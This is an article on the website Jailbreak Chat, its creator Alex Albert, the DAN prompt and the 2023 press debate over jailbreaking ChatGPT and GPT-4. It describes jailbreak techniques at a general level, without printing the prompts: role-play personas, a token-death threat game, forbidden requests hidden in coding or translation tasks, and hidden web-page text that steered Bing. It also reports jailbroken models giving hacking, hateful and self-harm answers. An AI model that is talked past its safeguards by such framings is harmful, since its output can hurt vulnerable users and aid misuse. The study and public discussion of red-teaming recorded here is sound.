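# Press coverage of Jailbreak Chat and the public debate over ChatGPT jailbreaking

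## ChatGPT's refusals and the start of Jailbreak Chat, November 2022 to early March 2023

Jailbreak Chat was a website that collected jailbreaks for ChatGPT. A jailbreak is a prompt, the text a user types to a chatbot, written to get an answer that the chatbot's developer trained it to refuse. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, built the site in early 2023, a few months after the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reporters wrote about Albert and the site in March and April 2023, after he published jailbreaks of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, and their stories contributed to a public argument over whether jailbreaking was a hobby, unpaid security research or misuse. By then people had been jailbreaking ChatGPT for more than three months, and the press had already covered a prompt known as DAN.

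### Why ChatGPT refuses, and why rewording can work

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. After this first training, the program is called a base model. It will continue almost any text, including text that no company wants its product to write, so OpenAI trains it further in a stage called fine-tuning. Much of fine-tuning relies on human feedback. People write and rate sample answers, and the training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable. ChatGPT learns to refuse requests through this process. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) cites a Time magazine investigation into one part of the work, for which OpenAI paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it.

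OpenAI's content policy ruled out hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception, Vice reported in February 2023. Developers also run separate filters that check what users type and what the model writes back. The word "guardrails" covers both these filters and the model's training. OpenAI told Bloomberg's Rachel Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models but would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies (*Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, 2023).

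Metz gave lock-picking as an example of a refusal. ChatGPT declined to answer a direct question about it on the ground that picking locks is illegal. It explained the tools and steps when it was first asked to play a villainous character and then asked the same question.

A few months later, *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper on how safety training fails, gave the best-known technical explanation of why a change of wording could matter so much. One cause is that the model's goals can conflict. Training rewards it both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set one against the other. For example, if a prompt orders the model to stay in character, refusing would break that instruction. The other cause is that the model learned its abilities from far more text than any safety training can cover, so some phrasings of a forbidden request fall outside what it learned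 to refuse.

Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions, told The Washington Post that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to a system that kept its hazardous capabilities. This is a fair description of fine-tuning, but it can mislead, because a jailbreak does not switch off the fine-tuning and expose the base model. The fine-tuned model still answers, and often gives the forbidden reply because it was trained to do as the user asks. Wording has also continued to matter. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted an account of a White House report on a jailbreak of Fable, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The account centered on how testers had phrased a request to check some computer code.

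### A word from the iPhone

The term "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones. Wired explained in 2023 that jailbreaking usually meant removing the artificial limits on a device such as an iPhone, so that its owner could install apps Apple had not approved. Vice had already compared the two kinds of jailbreaking in February of that year. Albert (2023) also made the comparison in *Report #5*, an issue of his newsletter, recalling how popular the practice had been with iPhone owners a decade before. Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone as a kid and found it "very strange to be on the other side of that".

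Jailbreaking a phone changes the software on the device, whereas a ChatGPT jailbreak is a piece of text that works within a single conversation and changes nothing on OpenAI's servers. The user has to paste it in again for each new conversation. Anyone who can copy text can use one, and a website can hold dozens.

Red teaming, the other borrowed term, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Albert traced it to the testing of one's own war plans. OpenAI hired red teamers to attack its models for months before a release. Albert observed that people often used "jailbreaking" and "red teaming" as synonyms, and the techniques do overlap. But a hired red teamer reports to the company, whereas someone who posts a working jailbreak on a public forum informs OpenAI and everyone else at the same time.

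### DAN and the first round of coverage

Users broke ChatGPT's safety features in less than a day, according to *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the chatbot's first week. The post reviewed the methods then in circulation and found that OpenAI seemed to have already blocked some of them, including one that had still worked on 4 December. In *A new AI game*, also written on 4 December, Willison (2022) described coaxing the chatbot into suggesting crimes and treated it as a pastime.

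The early record contradicts a claim that later coverage helped to spread, that DAN was the earliest known jailbreak on GPT models. Vice made the claim in March 2023 in *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early study of jailbreak prompts, dates their spread on Reddit and the chat platform Discord to ChatGPT's release day. It takes that date from an earlier work, since the oldest prompts in its own collection are from December 2022, but the LessWrong post supports the date to within a day. Vice's own February story had also described a different role-play method as something users had tried before. DAN was the first jailbreak that the general press wrote about at length.

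A 22-year-old college student who gave The Washington Post only his first name, Walker, wrote the DAN prompt, short for "Do Anything Now". He had been reading a Reddit forum where users shared ways to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". In December 2022 he posted a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play an AI without rules. The post, "DAN is my new friend", rose to the top of the forum. Walker said he had wanted to see how strict the restrictions were and did not want to make the chatbot evil.

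Within days the prompt stopped working for some users. They suspected that OpenAI was blocking it, so they rewrote the text until it worked again and numbered each new version. Version 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for refusing and "died" when the points ran out. Many users reported that the threat worked, although no user can shut ChatGPT down. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained to The Washington Post that the model does not feel fear. It generates probable next words, and in human writing, giving in is a probable response to a death threat.

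Version 5.0 of DAN drew press coverage two months after Walker's original. CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) appeared on 6 February, and other outlets followed within days. Their headlines played up the idea of a second, wicked personality. Kotaku Australia's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) promised answers both "amusing and upsetting". In *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann called the trick astonishingly easy and wrote that DAN could get around OpenAI's rules effortlessly.

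Futurism credited CNBC with the story, but CNBC had told its readers that the prompt did not always work. Vice's reporters also had mixed results. They got ChatGPT to take on the role, but when they asked for the worst word it knew and for a government secret, it refused both requests while staying in character. Much of the other evidence was screenshots and posts from Reddit, where people had little reason to share their failures. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought the guardrails weaker than they were, though nobody in February had measured how weak they were.

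In answers that reporters printed, DAN named the CIA as John F. Kennedy's killer and gave the date and minute at which machines would escape human control. The chatbot had invented both replies to fit a character with no rules. Other printed answers were nastier, including praise for dictatorship and a list of words common in racist and homophobic arguments. These supported a point that Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, made to Vice, which was that safety measures added after the main training have inherent limits because the model has already learned from toxic text.

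OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either The Washington Post or Vice, but the creator of version 6.0 told Vice that he disliked the political biases he saw in ChatGPT and wanted to expose them. Vice responded in the same article that the restrictions he objected to came out of years of research on bias against minorities. SessionGloomy spoke later to Pero, of the online magazine Inverse, in late March at the earliest, since OpenAI had already begun connecting ChatGPT to the internet. He described jailbreaking as "almost like a hobby, but not really", and also as a response to needless censorship. In mid-February, Getahun (2023) had examined why people were so drawn to making the chatbot break its rules in *Breaking ChatGPT*, an article for Business Insider.

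### How Jailbreak Chat worked

By February 2023, there were plenty of jailbreaks but no obvious place to find them. A prompt might be far down a long Reddit thread, below several rewritten versions, with no sign of which one still worked. Albert's site, Jailbreak Chat, addressed that problem. He had started writing prompts the previous summer, while experimenting with OpenAI's older model GPT-3. The site's exact launch date is uncertain. Shen and colleagues found prompts on it from February 2023 onward, and Albert said that it came before his newsletter, which started late that month.

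Albert filled the site with prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums and ones he had written himself. Visitors could submit their own, copy any prompt to paste into ChatGPT, and vote prompts up or down according to how well they worked. By mid-March the site listed about 70 prompts, and Shen and colleagues eventually collected 79 from it. The *Jailbreak Chat* page on Product Hunt, a directory of new apps, carried the tagline "The largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet". That claim does not hold for 2023 as a whole, because the same researchers took 405 jailbreak prompts from FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing site, and 225 from a single Reddit forum. Those totals run to the end of the year, so they don't show which collection was the largest in March.

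Votes are a rough guide to whether a jailbreak works. One visitor might try a prompt on a mild question and another on a dangerous one, and their votes would not show the difference. OpenAI was also changing the model. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that updates went out weekly, so a vote cast in February might not reflect how well a prompt worked in March.

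Albert announced a "jailbreak score" in his newsletter on 16 March 2023. In *Report #4*, he described it as a method he had devised to test how effective a jailbreak is at producing output that gets past OpenAI's content filters. He gave the details in a Twitter thread. A role-play prompt called Evil Confidant scored highest.

The score was soon outdated. Albert had computed it on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 two days before the announcement. He told readers this and promised new scores once OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-4. When Metz wrote about the site in April, Evil Confidant appeared to work only occasionally on the newer model. A high score therefore showed how well a prompt had worked on one model at one time, and was not a general rating of the prompt.

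Albert told Vice that he wanted Jailbreak Chat to give the jailbreak community a central repository, where people could look through existing prompts and build on them, and to let people test the models. GeeksforGeeks' *What is Jailbreak Chat and How Ethical is it Compared to ChatGPT?* quotes him on the site calling it "a fun side project" for showing his own jailbreaks and sharing those of fellow enthusiasts. The two accounts are compatible, and he gave both after the site had launched. He publicly defended jailbreaking more fully on 23 March, when people who had seen his GPT-4 posts asked him why he did it.

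Albert told VentureBeat, in *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, that his newsletter, The Prompt Report, grew out of Jailbreak Chat because he wanted somewhere to write about his jailbreaking and AI news. His online archive dates the fifth issue to 23 March 2023, so the first would have appeared on 23 February if the newsletter was weekly. *Report #1* offered help with writing better prompts, a digest of prompt news, new jailbreaks and the occasional joke. Its opening did not mention security.

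In *Report #2*, Albert welcomed almost 1,000 new subscribers to the newsletter after one week. Growth then slowed to 414 new subscribers in the week before the first GPT-4 jailbreaks appeared, and rose to 1,304 in the week after.

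## GPT-4 is released and jailbroken, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately, with a usage cap, and developers could join a waiting list. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months adjusting the model using lessons from ChatGPT and its own red teaming. It called the results its best ever on "refusing to go outside of guardrails", "though far from perfect".

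OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the model, describes a new step in fine-tuning, in which a copy of GPT-4 graded the model's replies against a written rubric. The model earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and also for answering harmless ones, because an early version had refused too many of those. OpenAI also collected ratings from workers who tried to get around the refusals, and it used data from earlier models to reduce the number of successful jailbreaks.

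OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the training "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks. In the announcement, it also said that the easiest way to jailbreak the new model was through the system message, the standing instructions that a developer writes for it. Neither Vice nor VentureBeat mentioned these admissions when they covered the jailbreaks that followed.

### Albert's test and OpenAI's 82%

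Albert tested every jailbreak from his site on GPT-4 and had his results by Wednesday night. He published them on 16 March in his newsletter, under the title "GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks". He counted only 7 of the roughly 70 prompts as high-quality jailbreaks. Most of the others could still get curse words and slightly offensive jokes out of the model, but it "completely shut down" when he asked for something like instructions for building a weapon.

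OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Albert wrote that he had thought the number "way too high" until his own test persuaded him the company was "pretty much on the money". But the two figures measure different things, and their closeness is partly a coincidence.

OpenAI's 82% figure is the relative drop in the rate of forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 had given a forbidden answer to 40 requests in every 100, GPT-4 would have given one to about 7. To measure the rate, the company wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or crime, and similar content, ran them through each model, and used software classifiers and human reviewers to decide which replies contained the forbidden material. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a plain question about making a bomb as an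 example of a request for such content. OpenAI called its test prompts "challenging" but did not describe them as jailbreaks. Albert's paraphrase, that the company had cut "adversarial outputs" by 82%, made the figure sound like a measure of resistance to jailbreaking.

Albert, by contrast, counted the prompts that worked, relying on his own quick judgment of what qualified. He gave no matching count for GPT-3.5. Since the site took submissions from anyone, some of the 70 prompts may never have met his standard on the older model either, in which case GPT-4's improvement was smaller than his result suggests. Other prompts and another standard could also produce a very different result. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, a study from May 2023, reported an average jailbreak success rate of 87.2% on GPT-4.

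Still, Albert's test is good evidence that someone who copied a prompt from Jailbreak Chat that week and asked GPT-4 for something dangerous would usually have failed. The test can't show how hard it was to write a new jailbreak, because people had written those 70 prompts for older models and OpenAI had had months of similar attempts to train on. OpenAI's rate is better for comparing two models on a fixed set of bad requests, but it reveals little about a determined user, who needs only one working prompt and can reuse it. Albert seems to have understood this. In the same newsletter, he predicted that new jailbreaks would come, though they would take more thought, and said he was already working on a few.

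### The jailbreaks of 16 and 18 March

At 10:04 p.m. on 16 March, Albert announced on Twitter "the first jailbreak for ChatGPT-4 that gets around the content filters every time". His example showed GPT-4 writing instructions for hacking into someone's computer. The prompt hid the forbidden request inside a programming task, an idea that came from Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student in computer science at Georgia Tech. Albert credited Kumar in the post and said that he had "just generalized it". He later told VentureBeat that the work took him about a day, and that the hardest part was making a single prompt work for every kind of question.

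By Albert's count, the post drew more than 1.4 million views. It also reached number 4 on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, with over 440 upvotes. The newsletter reporting that most of the jailbreaks he had collected failed on GPT-4 had gone out the same day to fewer than 2,000 subscribers, judging by totals he gave later. He had also posted those results in a Twitter thread, but mentioned no comparable response to it. News of his GPT-4 jailbreak therefore probably reached far more people than his finding that the model was much harder to break.

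On 18 March Albert added two more GPT-4 jailbreaks to the site, named Ucar and AIM. He compared them to the dreams within dreams in the film *Inception* and called them "highly effective", but gave no test results. Elaborate fictions like these could still succeed on GPT-4, although the simple role-play jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-3.5 mostly no longer did. This complicates Albert's statement to Vice that GPT-4 no longer allowed the role-play jailbreaks that had worked on the earlier model.

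### Vice and the "closed-source AI dystopia"

Vice had published its article by 23 March, when Albert mentioned it in his newsletter. According to its headline, the amateurs jailbreaking GPT said they were preventing a "closed-source AI dystopia". Makers of closed-source software keep its inner workings private.

Vice's headline attributed to a whole community a view that, in the article, is mainly Albert's. He told Vice he was worried about a future "GPT-X" whose values the public could not discern because AI companies had settled them behind closed doors. He did not see bad words or poor hacking instructions as the problem. "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" he asked. If OpenAI did decide, he wanted it to be specific about its values and to take more input from the public. Kumar, the only other jailbreaker Vice quoted, also complained of secrecy, but he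 talked mostly about harmful text and how to test for it. Neither man uses the word "dystopia" in the article, although Albert had written in his newsletter that relying on models to decide which content "crosses the line" could get "dystopian real fast".

In the technical report, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It disclosed more about refusals. The system card reproduces part of the rubric used to grade them, which is some of what Albert was asking for. But the rubric does not show who chose the rules or why.

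Kumar's explanation of his jailbreak anticipated the one that *Jailbroken* gave a few months later. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be both helpful and harmless, and his prompt used the first aim against the second. He told Vice that jailbreaks like his would end as developers got better at balancing the two. He was less hopeful when he told the technology site Tech Monitor that the two aims were inherently contradictory.

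He also wanted AI models to carry warnings so that parents could decide whether their children should use them. He wanted OpenAI to be more open about its red teaming, and to start a bug bounty or hire a larger red team from more varied backgrounds. At the time, OpenAI accepted bug reports but did not pay for them. OpenAI itself acknowledged in the system card that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this probably influenced what they looked for. In April, the Financial Times (2023) identified Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, as the only African tester.

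The prompts that Kumar gave Vice had produced hostile arguments about Mexicans and atheists, as well as guidance on suicide and overdosing. Vice ran them again a week after receiving them and got different answers. The overdose prompt now produced advice on overcoming an addiction to pills. The answer about atheists opened with the same hostility but ended with a call for tolerance. Vice wrote that OpenAI appeared to have patched the prompts and that the responses had visibly "been edited".

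Vice's retest does not establish that OpenAI had updated the model. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, as OpenAI cautioned beside some of the examples in its technical report, and Vice did not say that it had run each prompt several times. Nobody at OpenAI confirmed a fix. An update is still plausible, because Kumar also found that his attack no longer produced hate speech against minorities as easily. Albert told VentureBeat that, in his experience, OpenAI did not usually patch jailbreaks quickly, and most stopped working after further fine-tuning or the release of a new model.

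Vice quoted Aviv Ovadya, an AI researcher who had served on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4. Ovadya had tweeted that red teaming was incredibly important but that he was increasingly concerned it was "far from sufficient". Vice wrote that "team members" had found OpenAI's approach inadequate, but Ovadya was the only one it quoted.

His worry also differed from Kumar's. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, an interview from the same month, he said that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system under test, whereas GPT-4 could damage things outside itself, such as public institutions and trust. He thought a bigger red team or a bug bounty would not solve that, and he wanted developers to give early access to people building tools against fraud and manipulation. He also thought it was not enough to give everyone the technology or to rely on companies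 to be responsible. He suggested that a representative sample of the public might decide where the guardrails should go, which is close to Albert's demand for public input.

OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment. Its co-founder Greg Brockman had tweeted on 16 March, before Albert's post, that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models.

### VentureBeat's interview

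VentureBeat interviewed Albert through Twitter messages and published the interview the week after GPT-4's release. Its introduction called the jailbreak "a stark reminder of the security risks" of increasingly capable AI and warned of advanced models "in the wrong hands".

Asked about the ethics of jailbreaking GPT-4, Albert told VentureBeat that "the safety and risk concerns are overplayed at the moment". He said he had started jailbreaking because it was fun, and referred VentureBeat to his newsletter for his three reasons for continuing. He hoped the new jailbreak would prove to others that jailbreaking GPT-4 was possible, as Roger Bannister had done for the four-minute mile. He wanted society to think about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, but he also said that people could not and should not stop AI. VentureBeat quoted no one else, so the warnings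 in the article's introduction were its own.

Albert had the stronger argument on the hacking example. He called such instructions "terrible", and VentureBeat did not report checking whether they would work. In its system card, OpenAI judged GPT-4's cybersecurity abilities "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models, though it expected the model to make some steps of an attack cheaper. Albert's reassurance is less convincing for the answers that Kumar's prompts had produced, because encouragement to commit suicide can hurt a vulnerable reader even if the model has no special expertise.

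Albert gave VentureBeat almost the same statement about closed doors that he gave Vice, but in the VentureBeat version the trouble comes with GPT-4, which was already public, instead of with the release of a future "GPT-X". VentureBeat noted that it had edited the interview for length and clarity, so the change may not have been his.

### Who was first, and how fast

VentureBeat wrote in its headline that a hacker had demonstrated flaws in GPT-4 "just one day after launch", but its introduction more accurately gave the time as "within days". Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, had reported the release by 5:05 p.m. Eastern time on 14 March. Albert's post came slightly more than two days after that, whether its time stamp is in American or universal time. The "one day" may come from how long he said the prompt took him to write.

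Vice's phrase "within two days" referred to Kumar and is better supported. If Vice waited a full week before retesting Kumar's prompts and still published by 23 March, he must have sent them by about 16 March.

Albert's claim to the "first jailbreak" can be true only with the words that followed, "every time", because he had reported earlier the same day that seven older jailbreaks still worked. The qualified claim is hard to check because he published no success rate. Wired later reported that Alex Polyakov, who runs the AI security company Adversa AI, had broken GPT-4 within hours. The company's newsletter *Towards Trusted AI Week 16* (2023) describes "the first GPT-4 jailbreak" as published two hours after the release. But its *Towards Trusted AI Week 12* (2023) dates the company's piece on jailbreaking GPT-4 to 15 March, which is a day before Albert's claim but late for a piece published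 two hours after the release.

The two articles also divided the credit differently. VentureBeat's introduction named Albert alone as having found a way past the safety mechanisms, and Kumar appeared only when Albert mentioned him in an answer. Vice named Kumar as the inventor and quoted him at length, but did not mention that Albert had generalized the idea and posted the version that spread.

Vice also wrote that Kumar "came up with" the jailbreak in the two days after the release, but the method was older. Kumar told Tech Monitor that he had tried his existing technique on GPT-4 as soon as it came out, and that it worked again, with somewhat less vicious results. He had also emailed OpenAI about the workarounds he had found, but heard nothing back until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. Albert's newsletter also places Kumar's attempt to reach OpenAI weeks before the 16 March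 post, and therefore before GPT-4 was public. If both accounts are right, Kumar jailbroke GPT-4 quickly by using a weakness he had already tried to report, which is a more serious criticism of OpenAI than the speed of the jailbreak. Neither Vice nor VentureBeat reported that he had tried to alert OpenAI.

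## Hobby, research or misuse: the argument of spring 2023

On 8 April 2023, Bloomberg published a profile of Albert that outlets in several other countries soon reran. The reporter, Metz, presented jailbreaking mainly as play. Albert treated a refusal from ChatGPT as a puzzle, and he said getting past one was "kind of like a video game". The article included only one forbidden answer, the mild one about picking a lock. Metz mentioned more dangerous answers without reproducing them, including instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, which a prompt disguised as a translation task could get from GPT-4.

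Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, placed Albert in a Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools, which she traced back to the phone phreaks of the 1950s, who hacked telephone systems. The phreaks' most famous trick was imitating the network's tones to call for free, so the comparison includes misuse as well as play. Burrell described most of the jailbreaking she saw as "playful hacker behavior", but she thought people could also use it in less playful ways, and she saw it as an early warning of how they would use AI tools against their makers' intentions.

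Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race" in which some jailbreaks would stop working as the models changed and people would find new ones. He had used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, and it picked Gonzaga, which lost. He had also written in hidden white text on his web page that Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a thought experiment, was one of his friends. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the claim.

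Riedl's stunt is the silliest example in the profile, but it points to a more serious problem than the lock-picking does. A person who jailbreaks ChatGPT changes only their own conversation, whereas hidden text on a web page can change what a chatbot tells somebody else. Metz did not draw this distinction, but Albert did the following week in *Is GPT-4 safe to use?*, an issue of his newsletter.

In its statement to Metz, OpenAI welcomed people who pushed its models but also threatened bans, which put careful testers in a difficult position. Albert described his testing on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. To calculate his jailbreak scores, he had combined each prompt with about 50 questions, ranging from requests for a bad word to help with weapons, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer was offensive. Testing 70 prompts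 this way would take about 3,500 requests, many of them for things OpenAI prohibited. A tester learned much more this way than by trying one jailbreak once and posting a screenshot, but also ran a greater risk of being banned.

### One article, several headlines

Bloomberg Law published the profile under Bloomberg's own headline, *Jailbreaking AI Chatbots Is the Tech Industry's New Pastime* (2023). Fortune ran the same text about two hours later under a headline that kept the video game reference but added "despite real-world dangers". On 11 April, the Indian broadcaster NDTV presented it as a story about a clever young man with the headline *22-Year-Old's 'Jailbreak' Prompts "Unlock Next Level" In ChatGPT* (2023). NDTV noted that its staff had changed only the headline.

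Bloomberg and Fortune both made stronger claims in their headlines than Metz did in the article. Metz described a "small but growing number of people", including professors and anonymous Reddit users, which is too few to make jailbreaking a whole industry's pastime. As for real-world dangers, Metz showed that a jailbroken chatbot would write instructions it should have refused, but reported no case of anyone acting on them.

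Two other outlets kept the word "pastime" in their headlines. TechCentral in South Africa ran *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023), and Gulf News in the United Arab Emirates ran *Jailbreaking AI Chatbots is tech's new pastime*. The Gulf News version also lacks the paragraph about the Molotov cocktail and the chatbot's answer on lock-picking. With that headline and hardly any mention of harm, it was the most lighthearted version of the profile.

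Albert's argument for jailbreaking was missing from every version, although he had published it two weeks earlier and Vice and VentureBeat had quoted parts of it. Metz quoted him only on the video game.

### Jailbreaking as security work

Wired's April article took a more serious view. It quoted Albert, a student who collected prompts, alongside professional security researchers, including Polyakov of Adversa AI. It warned that jailbreaking could lead to crime once businesses had connected chatbots to more of their work. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, similarly told Tech Monitor that she was less worried about offensive text on the internet than about an AI system going wrong inside critical infrastructure.

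Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch* presented jailbreaking as safety testing, despite its alarming title. It described a red team as "officially-sanctioned jailbreaking" and included interviews with two people who had served on OpenAI's red team. Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had got GPT-4 to produce material that might help a money launderer, but thought a criminal would do better to ask a human. Lauren Kahn, of the Council on Foreign Relations, had tested an early version without guardrails and judged it unlikely to be an effective weapon, though she added that she might not have been "creatively malicious" enough.

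The table compares four of the articles.

| Outlet and headline | People quoted | Harm shown | OpenAI's reply | Main framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice, "The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia" | Albert, Kumar, Ovadya | Hostile text about Mexicans and atheists; guidance on suicide and overdosing | Did not respond | Resistance to corporate secrecy |
| VentureBeat, "Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch" | Albert | Mention of computer-hacking instructions | None printed | Misuse |
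| Metz for Bloomberg, "Jailbreaking AI Chatbots Is the Tech Industry’s New Pastime" | Albert, Burrell, Riedl, an OpenAI spokesperson | Lock-picking instructions; mention of a Molotov cocktail | Welcomes testing, may ban persistent rule-breakers | Hobby |
| Freethink, "How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch" | Albert, Frase, Kahn, Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face | Mostly findings from official tests | No new comment; quotes Brockman's post | Safety testing |

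The choice of sources seems to explain the framing better than the severity of the outputs does. Freethink talked to professional testers and wrote about testing, while Metz talked to academics who found the practice interesting and, in Riedl's case, had tried it for fun. Worse outputs did not lead to more alarmed coverage. Vice had the nastiest material of the four but gave the most room to the jailbreakers' politics, and VentureBeat based the gravest warning on hacking instructions that Albert himself called terrible.

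Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that fun was still his "prevailing reason" for jailbreaking, though he also thought it was useful.

### A thousand amateurs

In *Why everyone should write jailbreaks*, the newsletter issue of 23 March, Albert (2023) gave three reasons for creating and sharing jailbreaks. The first was that a thousand people writing them would discover many more methods than "10 AI researchers stuck in a lab", and that it was better to find the weaknesses now than in five years, when the models would be far more powerful.

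Albert's own jailbreaks are decent evidence for this. The one from 16 March combined Kumar's attack on Bing with an idea from a research paper Albert had found on Twitter. He wrote another after reading that GPT's training text was mostly English and wondering whether its safety training was less thorough in other languages. In April he took less than ten minutes to write a simple role-play that worked on GPT-4, although he had told readers a month earlier that jailbreaking the new model would take much more thought. He found it almost embarrassing that one person could do this after OpenAI had spent six months on the problem.

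People with more experience agreed that more testers were needed. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had been on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 and thought the next one should be ten times bigger, or even 100 times. In May, *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on plans for a public test of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the test's organizers, said "we need thousands of people". Some of the work might not need people, however. Preamble, a safety company that worked with OpenAI, told Tech Monitor that it was using one language model to attack another because testing by hand was tedious.

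But having many people test a model differs from posting their results for everyone. The White House's hackers would work with the companies' consent, on models the companies had supplied. Albert's site gave the same prompts to hobbyists, OpenAI and anyone who wanted to do harm.

Albert had two answers to this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that determined people could find most of the information online anyway, and that jailbroken answers were not very good. In early April, he had written in *How OpenAI took the fun out of GPT-4* that a jailbroken GPT-4 gave only "the most basic (and inaccurate)" instructions for hacking a computer. Frase's and Kahn's tests also suggest this. Albert was probably right that weapons or hacking instructions from GPT-4 added little danger in the spring of 2023.

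His argument was weaker for other models. In the same interview he said that the jailbreaks on his site worked on all the chatbots with slight changes, and that Claude, made by Anthropic, had gone into detail that left him "a little shocked". GPT-4's vague answers therefore didn't show what a published prompt might produce on another model. Keeping the worst outputs to himself did not help much either, because he published the prompts that had produced them. He said he would not post a jailbreak unless it had first got a chatbot to answer the most extreme questions he could think of, such as how to make a weapon.

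Albert defended publishing jailbreaks by saying he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI looked at his site and used its ideas in further training. OpenAI did not confirm this. If he was right, the site helped OpenAI as well as attackers, although attackers could use a prompt the same day and OpenAI had to wait until it next updated the model.

### The view under the fine-tuning

Albert's second reason was that jailbreaks revealed the base model underneath ChatGPT, which exposed the biases OpenAI had added in fine-tuning. He wanted to know what guidelines OpenAI gave the people who rated the model's answers. He acknowledged that the company had published some of this, but he thought it could do better.

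The premise that jailbreaking exposes the base model was wrong, and Albert more or less said so within two weeks. In his early April newsletter, he wrote that in his experience even jailbreaks could not get GPT-4 to answer as it had before its training on human feedback. He thought the base model would have written hacking instructions ten times more complex. Tech Monitor nevertheless repeated the older idea, writing that jailbreaking gives users access to "the unruly base model".

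Jailbreaks can still show some effects of fine-tuning. If a model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another, the user learns that it is able to answer but was trained not to. Testing many requests this way shows roughly what OpenAI wanted the model to refuse. Like the rubric in OpenAI's system card, it does not show who chose what to refuse or why, which was what Albert most wanted to know. OpenAI would have had to publish its full guidelines to show that. Researchers studying the effects of fine-tuning also had a better method, because, as Albert himself reported, OpenAI was offering some of them access to the base model.

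Albert also complained that fine-tuning made the model dull. Metz reported that he thought a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote more like Ernest Hemingway than the ordinary version did. Albert blamed OpenAI's training for "mode collapse", AI researchers' term for a model settling into a narrow range of answers, although he also linked to a post disputing that explanation. Labenz could compare the two versions better than most because he had used an earlier GPT-4 that did whatever he asked. He thought the released model might be slightly worse at some things, but he had seen no dramatic difference and suspected he was biased.

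### The clickbait of the AI world

The third reason was publicity. Albert wanted to bring people from outside "the AI bubble on Twitter" into the discussion, and jailbreaks caught their attention better than a technical post on LessWrong would. He told The Cognitive Revolution that jailbreaks were "the clickbait of the AI world". People would come to see what outrageous thing ChatGPT had said and, he hoped, stay for the larger questions, such as what limits society wanted to put on these systems.

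The coverage shows that jailbreaks drew people's attention, but it is less clear that those people went on to consider the larger questions. Albert said that many people who had seen an article about him asked what a jailbreak was, and then what the point of it was. Metz's profile presented Albert as a gamer and gave no hint that he cared who set the rules.

Shocking examples can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Albert repeatedly told reporters that bad words and poor hacking instructions were not the problem, but his posts and their articles showed those things. His favorite public example was GPT-4 explaining how it would turn all humans into paperclips. He used it partly because it was safe to print, but readers learned nothing from it about secretive companies, and little about the hidden web-page text that was already changing Bing's answers.

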